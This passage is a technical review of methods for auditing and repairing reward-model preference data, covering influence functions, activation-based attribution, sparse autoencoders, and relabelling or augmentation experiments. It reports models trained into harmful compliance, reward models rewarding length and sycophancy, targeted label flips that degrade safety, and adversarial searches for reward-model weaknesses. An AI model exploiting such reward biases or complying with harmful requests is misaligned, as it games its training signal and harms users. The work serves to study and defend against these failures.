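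In the most controlled of these tests, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models with and without all sentences containing a given grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test items that only the model trained with those sentences got right, then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences. For the largest model, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives such as "himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts, the best figure was 35%.

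Most of the other top-ranked sentences for grammar were still related to the pattern. For example, a sentence about a boy hurting his knee could support "the boy hurt himself". Facts were harder to remove than grammar. Deleting the supporting sentences from Wikipedia lowered accuracy on the facts they covered only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining and didn't test DataInf. But a reward model can also learn indirectly, as when it picks up a preference for length from correctly labelled comparisons, and influence scores could flag those comparisons too.

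None of these experiments establishes how well influence scores predict the results of retraining a large reward model. The standard test, which *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes for GPT-2, is to train 100 models on different random halves of the data, add up the influence scores of the examples in each half, and measure how well the totals rank the models by their actual loss. A second test is to remove between 50 and 300 of the top-ranked examples and retrain. Most developers could run the second test with low-rank adaptation and a dataset of 15,000 comparisons. It should include removing the same number of comparisons at random and, for length bias, the same number in which the longer answer won, because influence functions are worth the computation only if they beat both.

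## Finding the responsible comparisons with activations and interpretable features

Influence functions need a target set, so they can only trace a bias that someone already suspects. Two other approaches can find biases that nobody has named in advance. One uses the model's internal activations to compare how its behaviour changed with what each training comparison rewards. The other breaks the differences between chosen and rejected answers into features that people can read and name. Neither estimates the effect of removing a comparison, so only retraining can show whether they have found a cause.

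### Ranking comparisons by activation differences

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, represent a change in behaviour and a training comparison as directions in the same space. Suppose a model answered prompt $p$ with $r_0$ before preference training and with $r_1$ afterwards. They run both answers through the earlier model, average its activations over the tokens of each answer, and subtract. They then do the same for the two answers in each comparison $d$:

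$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,\text{chosen})-\bar a(p_d,\text{rejected})$$

Here $\bar a$ is the average activation. The score of a comparison is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_{\text{behaviour}}\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}$$

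Suppose the activations were two numbers, one that rises with length and one that rises with compliance. After training, the model's answers are slightly longer and much more compliant, so the behaviour vector is (1, 3). If a comparison's chosen answer complies and its rejected answer refuses, its vector is (0, 2) and it scores 0.95. Swapping the two answers gives (0, −2) and a score of −0.95. If the chosen answer differs only in being longer, the vector is (4, 0) and the comparison still scores 0.32, although it has nothing to do with compliance. Real behaviour vectors can also mix these features, since refusals are usually short.

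To look for unknown behaviours, Xiao and Aranguri calculate this score for every pairing of a few hundred random user prompts with a few hundred random comparisons. A clustering algorithm then groups prompts that match the same comparisons, and a person reads each group to work out what the prompts share. This method can only find fairly common behaviours. If one prompt in a thousand triggers a behaviour, a sample of 350 prompts has a 30% chance of including any such prompt.

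### Unwanted compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri tried this on OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and intermediate versions. The model's DPO stage used 378,341 comparisons. For each prompt, GPT-4o graded answers from a pool of 20 language models. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one.

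Two of the clusters concerned style. After DPO, the model used about six times as much bold formatting and gave longer replies to short greetings. A third cluster contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. Many of these requests included a harmless instruction about the form of the answer. In the matching comparisons, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

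The researchers measured the effect on 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each. Before DPO, the model almost never complied. After DPO, it complied 7.63% of the time, but it still rarely complied when the request came without the extra instruction. A safety test that used only plain requests would have missed the change. The 32-billion-parameter version complied about 25% of the time.

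They then averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 other prompts that triggered the problem and ranked all the comparisons against this average. They changed the top-ranked comparisons and repeated the whole DPO stage. As baselines, they also ranked the data with LESS, a gradient method, and with a language model that judged how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance after each retraining.

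| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 7.68% | 5.16% | 4.96% |
| Activation differences | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 6.38% | 6.33% | 1.66% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 6.71% | 2.57% | 2.51% |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 6.89% | 4.63% | 3.73% |

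Removing the 30,000 comparisons that ranked highest by activation differences cut harmful compliance by about 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Removing 30,000 at random cut it by only 13%, so the ranking had found comparisons that contributed to the behaviour. But swapping the labels of 30,000 random comparisons cut it by 35%, so part of the benefit of swapping didn't depend on which comparisons were chosen. Targeted removal lowered the rate by 57% relative to random removal, and targeted swapping lowered it by 67% relative to random swapping, so the gap between the two methods shrinks from about 15 percentage points to 10.

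Random swaps probably help because they weaken everything that DPO teaches, including the unwanted behaviour. The results for school mathematics fit this explanation. DPO had raised accuracy from 53.8% to 72.5%, and swapping 30,000 labels lowered it to about 68% whether the researchers chose them at random or by activations. Removing 30,000 comparisons had no measurable effect on mathematics. Refusals of safe requests rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after targeted removal and 11.2% after targeted swapping, but random removal and swapping gave almost the same figures. The side effects therefore seem to depend on how many labels change, and removal is the safer repair.

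The activation method was clearly ahead only when the researchers changed 30,000 comparisons. With 3,000 removed, both other rankings did better. Removing 12,000 chosen by gradients worked almost as well as removing 30,000 chosen by activations. Small differences in the table mean little, because the published margins of error cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The three random removals alone range from 6.67% to 8.18%.

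Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language-model judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts that define the behaviour. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers to each of 8,000 candidate prompts, with and without the extra instruction, from the model before and after DPO. Another language model rated all 3.2 million answers. The activation and gradient methods both used the 150 prompts, but the judge didn't need them, so the activation method may not be cheaper than the judge overall.

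Xiao and Aranguri also removed every comparison with an answer from any of the four source models most over-represented among the top-ranked comparisons. When they ranked comparisons by matching each one to its closest single behaviour vector, this cut harmful compliance by 85%, to 1.17%. But those four models had supplied the chosen answer in about a quarter of the dataset, and they ran no control that removed four models at random. Ranking with the language-model judge pointed to four other models, and removing those also lowered the rate, to 3.03%. The result is weak evidence that any particular model caused the harmful compliance.

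The researchers describe the top-ranked comparisons as mislabelled, but many people would agree with the label in one of their examples, where the chosen answer is a comic insult in mock-medieval English and the rejected one is a flat refusal. A developer might accept many such labels individually and still not want the behaviour they produce together.

This is unusually direct evidence that specific comparisons caused an unplanned behaviour in a released model. But it covers only one behaviour, and the labels came from GPT-4o, not humans. GPT-4o's mistakes may also resemble each other more than those of many separate raters, which would make them easier to find by similarity. And because DPO has no separate reward model, the experiment doesn't show that the method would work on one. An investigator could try building the behaviour vector from counterfactual pairs, but Xiao and Aranguri note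 that the method hasn't been tested on RLHF.

The researchers repeated the clustering on a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, and found a group of harmful role-play requests. On those prompts, harmful answers rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. The rise would probably be smaller on new prompts, because the clustering had selected these prompts for a change in behaviour. The researchers also didn't retrain the model to confirm the cause.

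### Breaking activations into readable features

An activation vector is hard to read because each of its numbers usually takes part in representing many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. If $x$ is the activation vector, the autoencoder calculates

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

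where $z$ records how active each feature is, TopK sets all but the $K$ largest values to zero, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offset $b$ to keep $\hat x$ close to $x$. With so few features available for each input, many of them come to stand for a single recognisable idea. A person or a language model then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a description of it.

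*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a forum post, applied sparse autoencoders to a 7-billion-parameter reward model to see which features raise its scores. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with such features built in. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the features to rank comparisons. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Their autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once.

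To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the chosen answers ($h^+$) and all the rejected ones ($h^-$), and calculated

$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h^++h^-$ across features. The constant stops rare features from dominating. If $C$ is 400, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.25, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.005. GPT-4o then rated the features with the strongest contrast for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. A comparison scores highly if its chosen answer activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than its rejected answer does.

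Shi and colleagues checked the ranking by flipping the labels of the top-scoring 5% of comparisons and training new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench for the 1-billion-parameter model.

| How the researchers chose the 5% to flip | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.30% | 89.39% |
| At random | 92.84% | 84.08% |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.89% | 76.82% |
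| Reward model's score gap | 77.70% | 57.54% |
| Safety features | 71.76% | 91.34% |

Flipping labels chosen by the safety features lowered safety accuracy the most and did not lower chat accuracy. Even flipping 0.5%, or roughly 500 labels, lowered safety accuracy to 83.11%. The reward model had clearly learned about safety from the comparisons selected with these features. The result also shows that errors concentrated on one subject do much more damage than the same number of random errors.

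Using the ranking to improve a reward model worked less well. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons, the best of the five amounts tried, raised safety accuracy from 92.30% to 94.20% for the smaller model and from 94.86% to 96.46% for the larger one. For the smaller model, removing the other amounts raised accuracy by about 1 point, and removing comparisons at random gave accuracies from 91.22% to 92.97%.

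Some low-scoring labels are also correct. In one published example, a user asks how to create a menacing atmosphere in a story, and the chosen answer helps while the rejected one refuses. The comparison has a negative safety score, but it teaches the reward model not to reward needless refusals. The feature descriptions also need checking. Shi and colleagues list one feature as unsafe even though GPT-4o and a human reader described it as active in text about avoiding harm.

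### Describing what a whole dataset rewards

An investigator may want to know what a dataset rewards in general before looking for individual comparisons. One way is to label every answer for a list of possible features, then use a regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to a reward model's score. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this for HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 Turbo to label 19 features.

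The researchers compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, one trained on three other datasets and one trained on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. With other features equal, the first model scored harmless answers 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and the second scored them 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81. Since the main difference between the models was the added data, this is reasonable evidence that training on HH-RLHF caused the preference for harmlessness.

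The second model still contradicted the human label in 26% of HH-RLHF comparisons, and GPT-4 Turbo tended to agree with the model. Where both reward models contradicted the label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both matched it. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the mismatch to noisy labels, though the language models may also share a bias. Their method can't find a feature that isn't on the list, and they didn't retrain a model to test their results.

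*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) derives its list of features from the data. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, with only 32 features and about four active in each comparison. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five comparisons in which it was strongly active. A smaller model then tried to apply the description to 300 other comparisons, and the researchers dropped any feature whose description didn't match its activity. They used a logistic regression to estimate how each remaining feature affected an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

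Even before the regression, the features show how the two answers in a comparison tend to differ, and so which preferences a reward model can learn from the dataset. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 models, they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote several answers with deliberately different values, they differed more in content.

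Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the preferences they found. The third column shows how much an answer's predicted win rate changes when it has more of the feature than its rival rather than less. If nothing else differs, −31 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Effect on win rate (points) | Comparisons with the feature |
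|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit comments | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

Few auditors would have thought to test Community Alignment for a preference against sustainability. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, so the raters had good reason to reject those answers. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about three-quarters of the raters placed themselves at the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these comparisons could still learn to penalise sustainability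 even where it is relevant. Since the labels are right, the remedy is to add prompts to which sustainability is relevant.

Chatbot Arena voters usually preferred answers that complied with harmful requests over answers that refused. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures a fixed list of traits, also found that arena votes don't favour less harmful answers. To test a fix, Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B. The swap raised accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Changes in accuracy on the other parts were within the margin of error.

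They report no control with random flips. But random flips should only pull a reward model's accuracy towards chance, and this model's accuracy fell well below chance, so it must have mattered which labels were flipped. The original votes probably weren't mistakes, since many voters seem to have wanted the answers they chose. A developer who flips those votes replaces the voters' preference with a safety policy.

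If a dataset identifies its raters, the same features can show what those raters disagree about. In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or lists. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

A short list of features leaves out much of what predicts raters' choices. A fine-tuned reward model predicted choices with an average AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.672 for the features. The features accounted for 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, so an audit of HH-RLHF that relied on them could easily miss an important bias. The features also show only what correlates with choices, not what causes them. Raters who seem to dislike uncertainty may really dislike unhelpful answers, although a reward model could learn to penalise uncertainty in either case.

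### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in what an investigator has to know or build before starting.

| Method | What it needs | Cost | What it finds | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | A trained reward model and a target set for a suspected bias | About 11 hours of computing for 100,000 comparisons | Individual comparisons | Changed the preference for length without improving accuracy; more promising for sycophancy |
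| Activation differences | The model before and after training, and prompts that show the behaviour | $30 to rank 378,341 comparisons, plus the cost of finding the prompts | Individual comparisons, or clusters if the behaviour is unknown | Cut one harmful behaviour by 63–78% in a DPO model |
| Autoencoder on a reward model | A trained reward model and an autoencoder trained on its activations | Training on 100 million tokens of general text, then on the comparisons | Features, then individual comparisons | Small gains from removal, large losses from deliberate flips |
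| Autoencoder on text embeddings | Only the comparisons and their labels | Embedding every answer, plus language-model calls to describe and check the features | Patterns across the dataset, then the comparisons that show them most | Large gain in safety from 1,000 flips |
| Regression on listed features | Reward scores and a list of features | Language-model labels for every answer | Patterns across the dataset | Not tested |

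Embeddings are the easiest place to start because the investigator needs no prior suspicion or trained reward model. Once a pattern looks harmful, people can review its strongest examples. Influence functions or activation differences are more useful when the fault is already visible in the model but no simple pattern in the data explains it.

A language-model judge competes well with methods based on activations and interpretable features once the investigator can describe the fault in words. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the judge gave the best result when the researchers removed only 3,000 comparisons. In the SAFER experiment, GPT-4o-mini did badly as the judge, and flipping the comparisons it ranked highest barely affected safety. Any new ranking should therefore have to beat both a random choice and a judge with clear instructions.

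Only the OLMo 2 retraining experiment in the table trained a policy, and its labels came from GPT-4o. The others measured how accurately a repaired reward model chose between existing answers.

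## Changing the data and retraining

Once an investigator has found the comparisons that seem responsible, developers can remove or relabel them. They can also balance the dataset on the unwanted feature, add comparisons written to discourage it, or pay raters for new labels. A repair works if the retrained reward model makes choices closer to people's on counterfactual pairs and still chooses between ordinary answers as well as before.

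### Removing suspect comparisons

Developers can remove a comparison without deciding which answer should have won, so removal suits comparisons in which the prompt is too vague for anyone to judge the answers or both answers are bad. Developers only have to assume that the suspect labels are wrong more often than the others, and that the remaining comparisons still cover the same kinds of question.

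A bias can survive if the audit misses even a small part of the data that causes it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured how little biased data a reward model needs to learn a preference for formatting. They took about 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, deleted those containing bold type or lists, and added a few biased ones. They made each biased comparison by stripping the formatting from an answer and labelling the formatted version as preferred. They trained reward models from Llama 3 8B on these mixtures and tested them, for each format, on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in that format.

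| Biased comparisons added | Chose the bold version | Chose the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The 0.14% is at most 100 comparisons, yet it raised the preference for lists by 20 points. These comparisons were unusually effective because their two answers had the same content, so the reward model could only fit the label by rewarding the format. The filter had also deleted any comparisons that might have trained the opposite preference. Biased labels in an ordinary dataset would probably have less effect per comparison. Still, if an audit had removed four-fifths of the biased comparisons from the 0.70% mixture, about 0.14% would have remained, enough for the reward model to choose lists 71.5% of the time.

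Developers could instead delete every comparison that contains the feature. Zhang and colleagues also tried this, which removed 57% of the data. The table compares the result with training on all the data and with a method that keeps all the data but changes the loss. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, excluding test pairs in which only one answer had the formatting.

| Training | Chose bold | Chose lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
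|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted answers deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All comparisons, two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deleting 57% of the comparisons removed the preference for formatting but lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points. The researchers didn't test deleting the same share at random, so the loss could come from having less data or from losing the kinds of question that people answer with lists.

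In the last row, the reward model gives each answer separate scores for quality and format, and the Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum. An extra penalty discourages correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items, so that format affects only the format score. This worked better than deletion, but it requires a feature that a program can count. The correlation is also unstable when the feature is rare, so the researchers grouped the comparisons that contained the formatting and skipped the penalty for batches without any.

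Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased rate for these pairs. The human rate is a better benchmark. People usually preferred the structured version in the counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues collected.

### Relabelling them

Flipping a label is equivalent to removing the comparison and then adding it back with the opposite label. Adding it back helps only if the flipped labels are more accurate than the labels that remain, which is hard to achieve. Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels are right, and an audit flags 100 comparisons, of which 60 are mislabelled. Removing the 100 leaves 760 correct labels out of 900, or 84.4%. Flipping them instead gives 820 out of 1,000, or 82%. Flipping would do better only if more than 87.5% of the flagged labels were wrong.

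Automatic methods seldom reach that level. Judges rejected only 47 of the 100 labels that influence functions had flagged for length bias. Relabelling makes more sense when people reread each flagged comparison, or when a known answer or written rule shows which response is better. Even then, it can't correct a shared bias or settle a difference of taste.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) provides the broadest comparison of removal and flipping, a benchmark of 13 automatic cleaning methods. Yeh and Li cleaned four datasets, trained Llama 3 8B on each version with DPO, and had a separate reward model score the policy's answers. The experiment measures policies, not repaired reward models, so it is only indirect evidence about whether cleaning removes a bias from a reward model. The table gives average scores for some methods.

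| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o as judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o as judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

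The method with the highest average score on all four datasets removed comparisons in which most of a committee of six public reward models disagreed with the label. Five of the methods had both a removal and a flipping version, and removal scored higher in 16 of the 20 cases across the datasets. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 comparisons that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Flipping the label doesn't fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

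These gains may not come from removing wrong labels. Selecting the 6,000 most complex prompts doesn't use the labels and discards about 96% of HH-RLHF, yet training on the selected data beat training on the full dataset, both there and on PKU-SafeRLHF. Complex prompts may be more useful, or DPO may have done better in this set-up with less training. Removing comparisons at random would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results don't include that control.

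They also don't settle how much to remove. Yeh and Li put the best amount at 20% to 30%, but with one method that removes the comparisons a reward model rates least convincing, scores on UltraFeedback fell steadily from 3.99 to 3.73 as removal rose from 10% to 40%, and all were below the score without cleaning. On HH-RLHF, the scores varied with no clear pattern. The committee's results suggest that more careful selection can outweigh a loss of data, but neither these scores nor the 57% deletion supports a general rule about quality and quantity.

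A committee can only find errors that most of its members don't share. Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that four reward models, on average, overvalued length, jargon and vagueness, and two of those four were among the six on the committee. A third member, ArmoRM, chose the bold version of an answer 98% of the time in tests by Zhang and colleagues. If most members prefer bold type, the committee will tend to remove labels in which the plain answer won, which strengthens the preference. The reward model that scored the policies might also have rewarded them for using bold type.

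### Balancing the data on a feature

Balancing means making the feature equally common among chosen and rejected answers. In the Skywork sample, the structured answer won 65.5% of the comparisons in which only one answer was structured. Developers could discard 310 of every 655 such wins, leaving 345 wins for each side. Balancing assumes that the imbalance has no good cause, and it can create a new bias if it does.

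Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons between a long and a short answer, and the long one is more accurate in 800. Raters choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time, regardless of length, so the long answer wins 740 comparisons. A reward model that can detect accuracy will learn to give the more accurate answer 2.20 extra points and to give nothing for length.

The developers notice that long answers win 74% of the time and discard 480 of those wins at random, leaving 260 wins each for long and short answers. The fitted reward for accuracy is still 2.20, but the reward model, which had no length bias before, now subtracts 1.05 points for length. Discarding comparisons because the long answer won changes the log-odds that the long answer wins by $\ln(260/740)$ in every kind of comparison, including those where the labels had trained the model correctly.

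The same repair would work if the reward model couldn't recognise accuracy at all. The model would have learned from the original data to give 1.05 points for length, and balancing would bring this to zero. The imbalance in the labels is the same in both cases, so the developers need to measure the bias on counterfactual pairs before they balance the data.

A safer method is to balance the answers instead of the outcomes. The developers could keep 200 comparisons in which the long answer is more accurate and the 200 in which the short one is, selecting them without looking at the labels. The long answer then wins half of the 400 comparisons, and the fitted reward for length is zero whether or not the model can recognise accuracy. Someone has to establish which answer is more accurate, and developers have to write accurate short answers if the dataset doesn't contain enough.

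### Adding counterfactual comparisons

Developers can also write new comparisons in which an answer with the unwanted feature loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had measured. For each feature, they found Skywork comparisons in which neither answer had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such comparisons per feature and trained the four existing reward models on them for three passes with low-rank adaptation. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data closer to normal use.

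Across the five features, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and the human rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results varied widely between features, as this table of changes in percentage points shows.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
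|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Results for vagueness and jargon clearly improved. For length, skew fell towards the human rate, but the reward models agreed with people on individual pairs only slightly more often, possibly by chance.

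Even for jargon, the repaired models learned to choose technical language about as rarely as people do, but they may not have learned when people want it. Their skew fell to about 22%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. Two judges who chose independently at those rates would disagree on about 33% of pairs. Miscalibration started above 50% and fell by 17 points, so it was still at least 33%, which gives no sign that the models chose jargon in the same cases as people.

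Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Both intervals include zero, so neither increase is certain, but overcorrection would explain them. Before the repair, the reward models chose structured answers about as often as people did and agreeable answers slightly less often. The training lowered both rates, moving them away from the human rates.

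This can happen because every added comparison pushes in the same direction. Take the earlier example in which an answer with a summary wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons. After the developers add $n$ comparisons in which the summary loses, the fitted score gap is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{600}{400+n}$$

The gap falls from 0.41 to 0 at $n=200$ and to −0.41 at $n=500$. If summaries make answers no better, adding 200 examples removes the bias and adding 500 reverses it. But if people really do prefer summaries 60% of the time, the original gap was correct and adding any examples makes it less accurate.

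For length, vagueness and sycophancy, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained only on the added comparisons. Nothing in that data countered the penalty, so the size of the correction depended on how many comparisons they added and how long they trained. Developers who use this repair should choose features whose skew in the reward model exceeds the human rate, measure the skew during training, and stop when it matches the human rate. Including comparisons in which the response with the feature should be preferred would also help, because the reward model could learn when to reward the feature.

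One training run can reduce several biases. When the researchers combined 500 comparisons each for length, jargon and vagueness, skew fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. The RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%.

### Adding comparisons without naming the bias

Three other methods add comparisons without requiring developers to list the unwanted features first. They differ in how they determine what the reward model should learn from the new comparisons.

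Crome, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, starts from what should matter. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer to a question good, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to be better or worse on one quality at a time. The better version wins each new comparison. Since an improved answer may also become longer, Crome adds neutral pairs, which set two answers against each other under an unrelated question and label them a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss on a neutral pair is

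$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(\Delta)+\ln\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

This is lowest when the scores are equal. Neither answer addresses the unrelated question, so the reward model learns not to give points for other differences between them, such as length or polish.

Crome raised average RewardBench accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5% for a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on UltraFeedback. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons that don't depend on the question, reached 83.5%. Crome's advantage over RRM came mostly from safety questions (84.1% against 73.1%), and it did worse than RRM on hard chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether reward models keep their rankings when someone paraphrases the answers or adds irrelevant text. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the new comparisons, a version of Crome that judges two answers together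 was 67.9% accurate on the altered answers, against 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. Every version with neutral pairs did better than one without them.

Crome depends on which attributes the language model treats as quality. If thoroughness is one of them, the new comparisons may reward length. The tie labels can also be wrong, because a developer would still prefer a harmless irrelevant answer to a harmful one. These tests measure general accuracy and robustness, so they don't establish how much Crome reduces a specific bias such as sycophancy.

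*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for a reward model's mistakes and retrains the model on them. To find good answers that score low, REFORM generates text with a policy trained on the preference data. At each word, it considers only the policy's most likely continuations and favours those that the reward model scores low, while keeping the text fluent. To find bad answers that score high, it uses a second policy, trained on reversed labels, and favours high-scoring continuations instead. Whenever a generated good answer scores below the original rejected answer, or a generated bad answer scores above the original chosen one, REFORM adds the pair to the training data with the intended label and retrains the reward model.

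The researchers applied this to the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fitted best, using Mistral 7B and two safety datasets. Accuracy on unaltered test comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. With 512 test comparisons per dataset, either drop could be due to chance. The repaired models lost less accuracy on average when the researchers padded answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but not when they capitalised harmful words.

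REFORM labels each answer according to which policy wrote it, and no person checks the label before retraining. If the policy trained to write good answers produces a bad one, the reward model may be right to score it low, and REFORM would then train the reward model to reverse a correct judgement. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the variants, in which case the search would select what raters see.

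*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe what a reward model rewards. Given two answers and their scores, the language model proposes specific behaviours that might explain the difference in scores. The researchers then add each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, they use the explanation as a positive example for further training.

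That training raised the share of proposed behaviours that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4% for one of the three reward models, with Qwen3 4B as the explainer. GPT-4o without special training reached 35.6%. For a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model, the share rose from 27.1% to 41.4%. More than half of the proposed behaviours still failed at least one test, so developers should test each one before basing a repair on it. The search also relied partly on prior assumptions, because the explainer's training data included two collections of known biases, one of them from Bharadwaj and colleagues.

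To repair the reward model, He and colleagues pick out behaviours that seem unrelated to quality and add them to rejected answers from Skywork. They check that the chosen answer is still better, then train the reward model on the modified data. They report better results on reward-hacking benchmarks with little loss of general ability. Like the repair by Bharadwaj and colleagues, theirs always puts the behaviour in the rejected answer, so it carries the same risk of overcorrection.

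No common benchmark ranks these methods. A targeted repair is easier to check when developers can identify the bias, because they know which preference should change and by how much. RewardExplainer suits a search for biases that nobody has identified, and REFORM suits a model that people may deliberately try to fool. Crome is the broadest of the three and makes most sense when the dataset has too few comparisons that isolate the qualities developers care about.

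### Collecting new labels

Collecting new labels is the most expensive option, but it may be the only one when most raters misread the task or shared a bias. Developers have to assume that better instructions will change what raters do. That is plausible for a bias toward longer responses, since raters can notice length and discount it, but much less plausible for persuasive falsehoods that they can't check.

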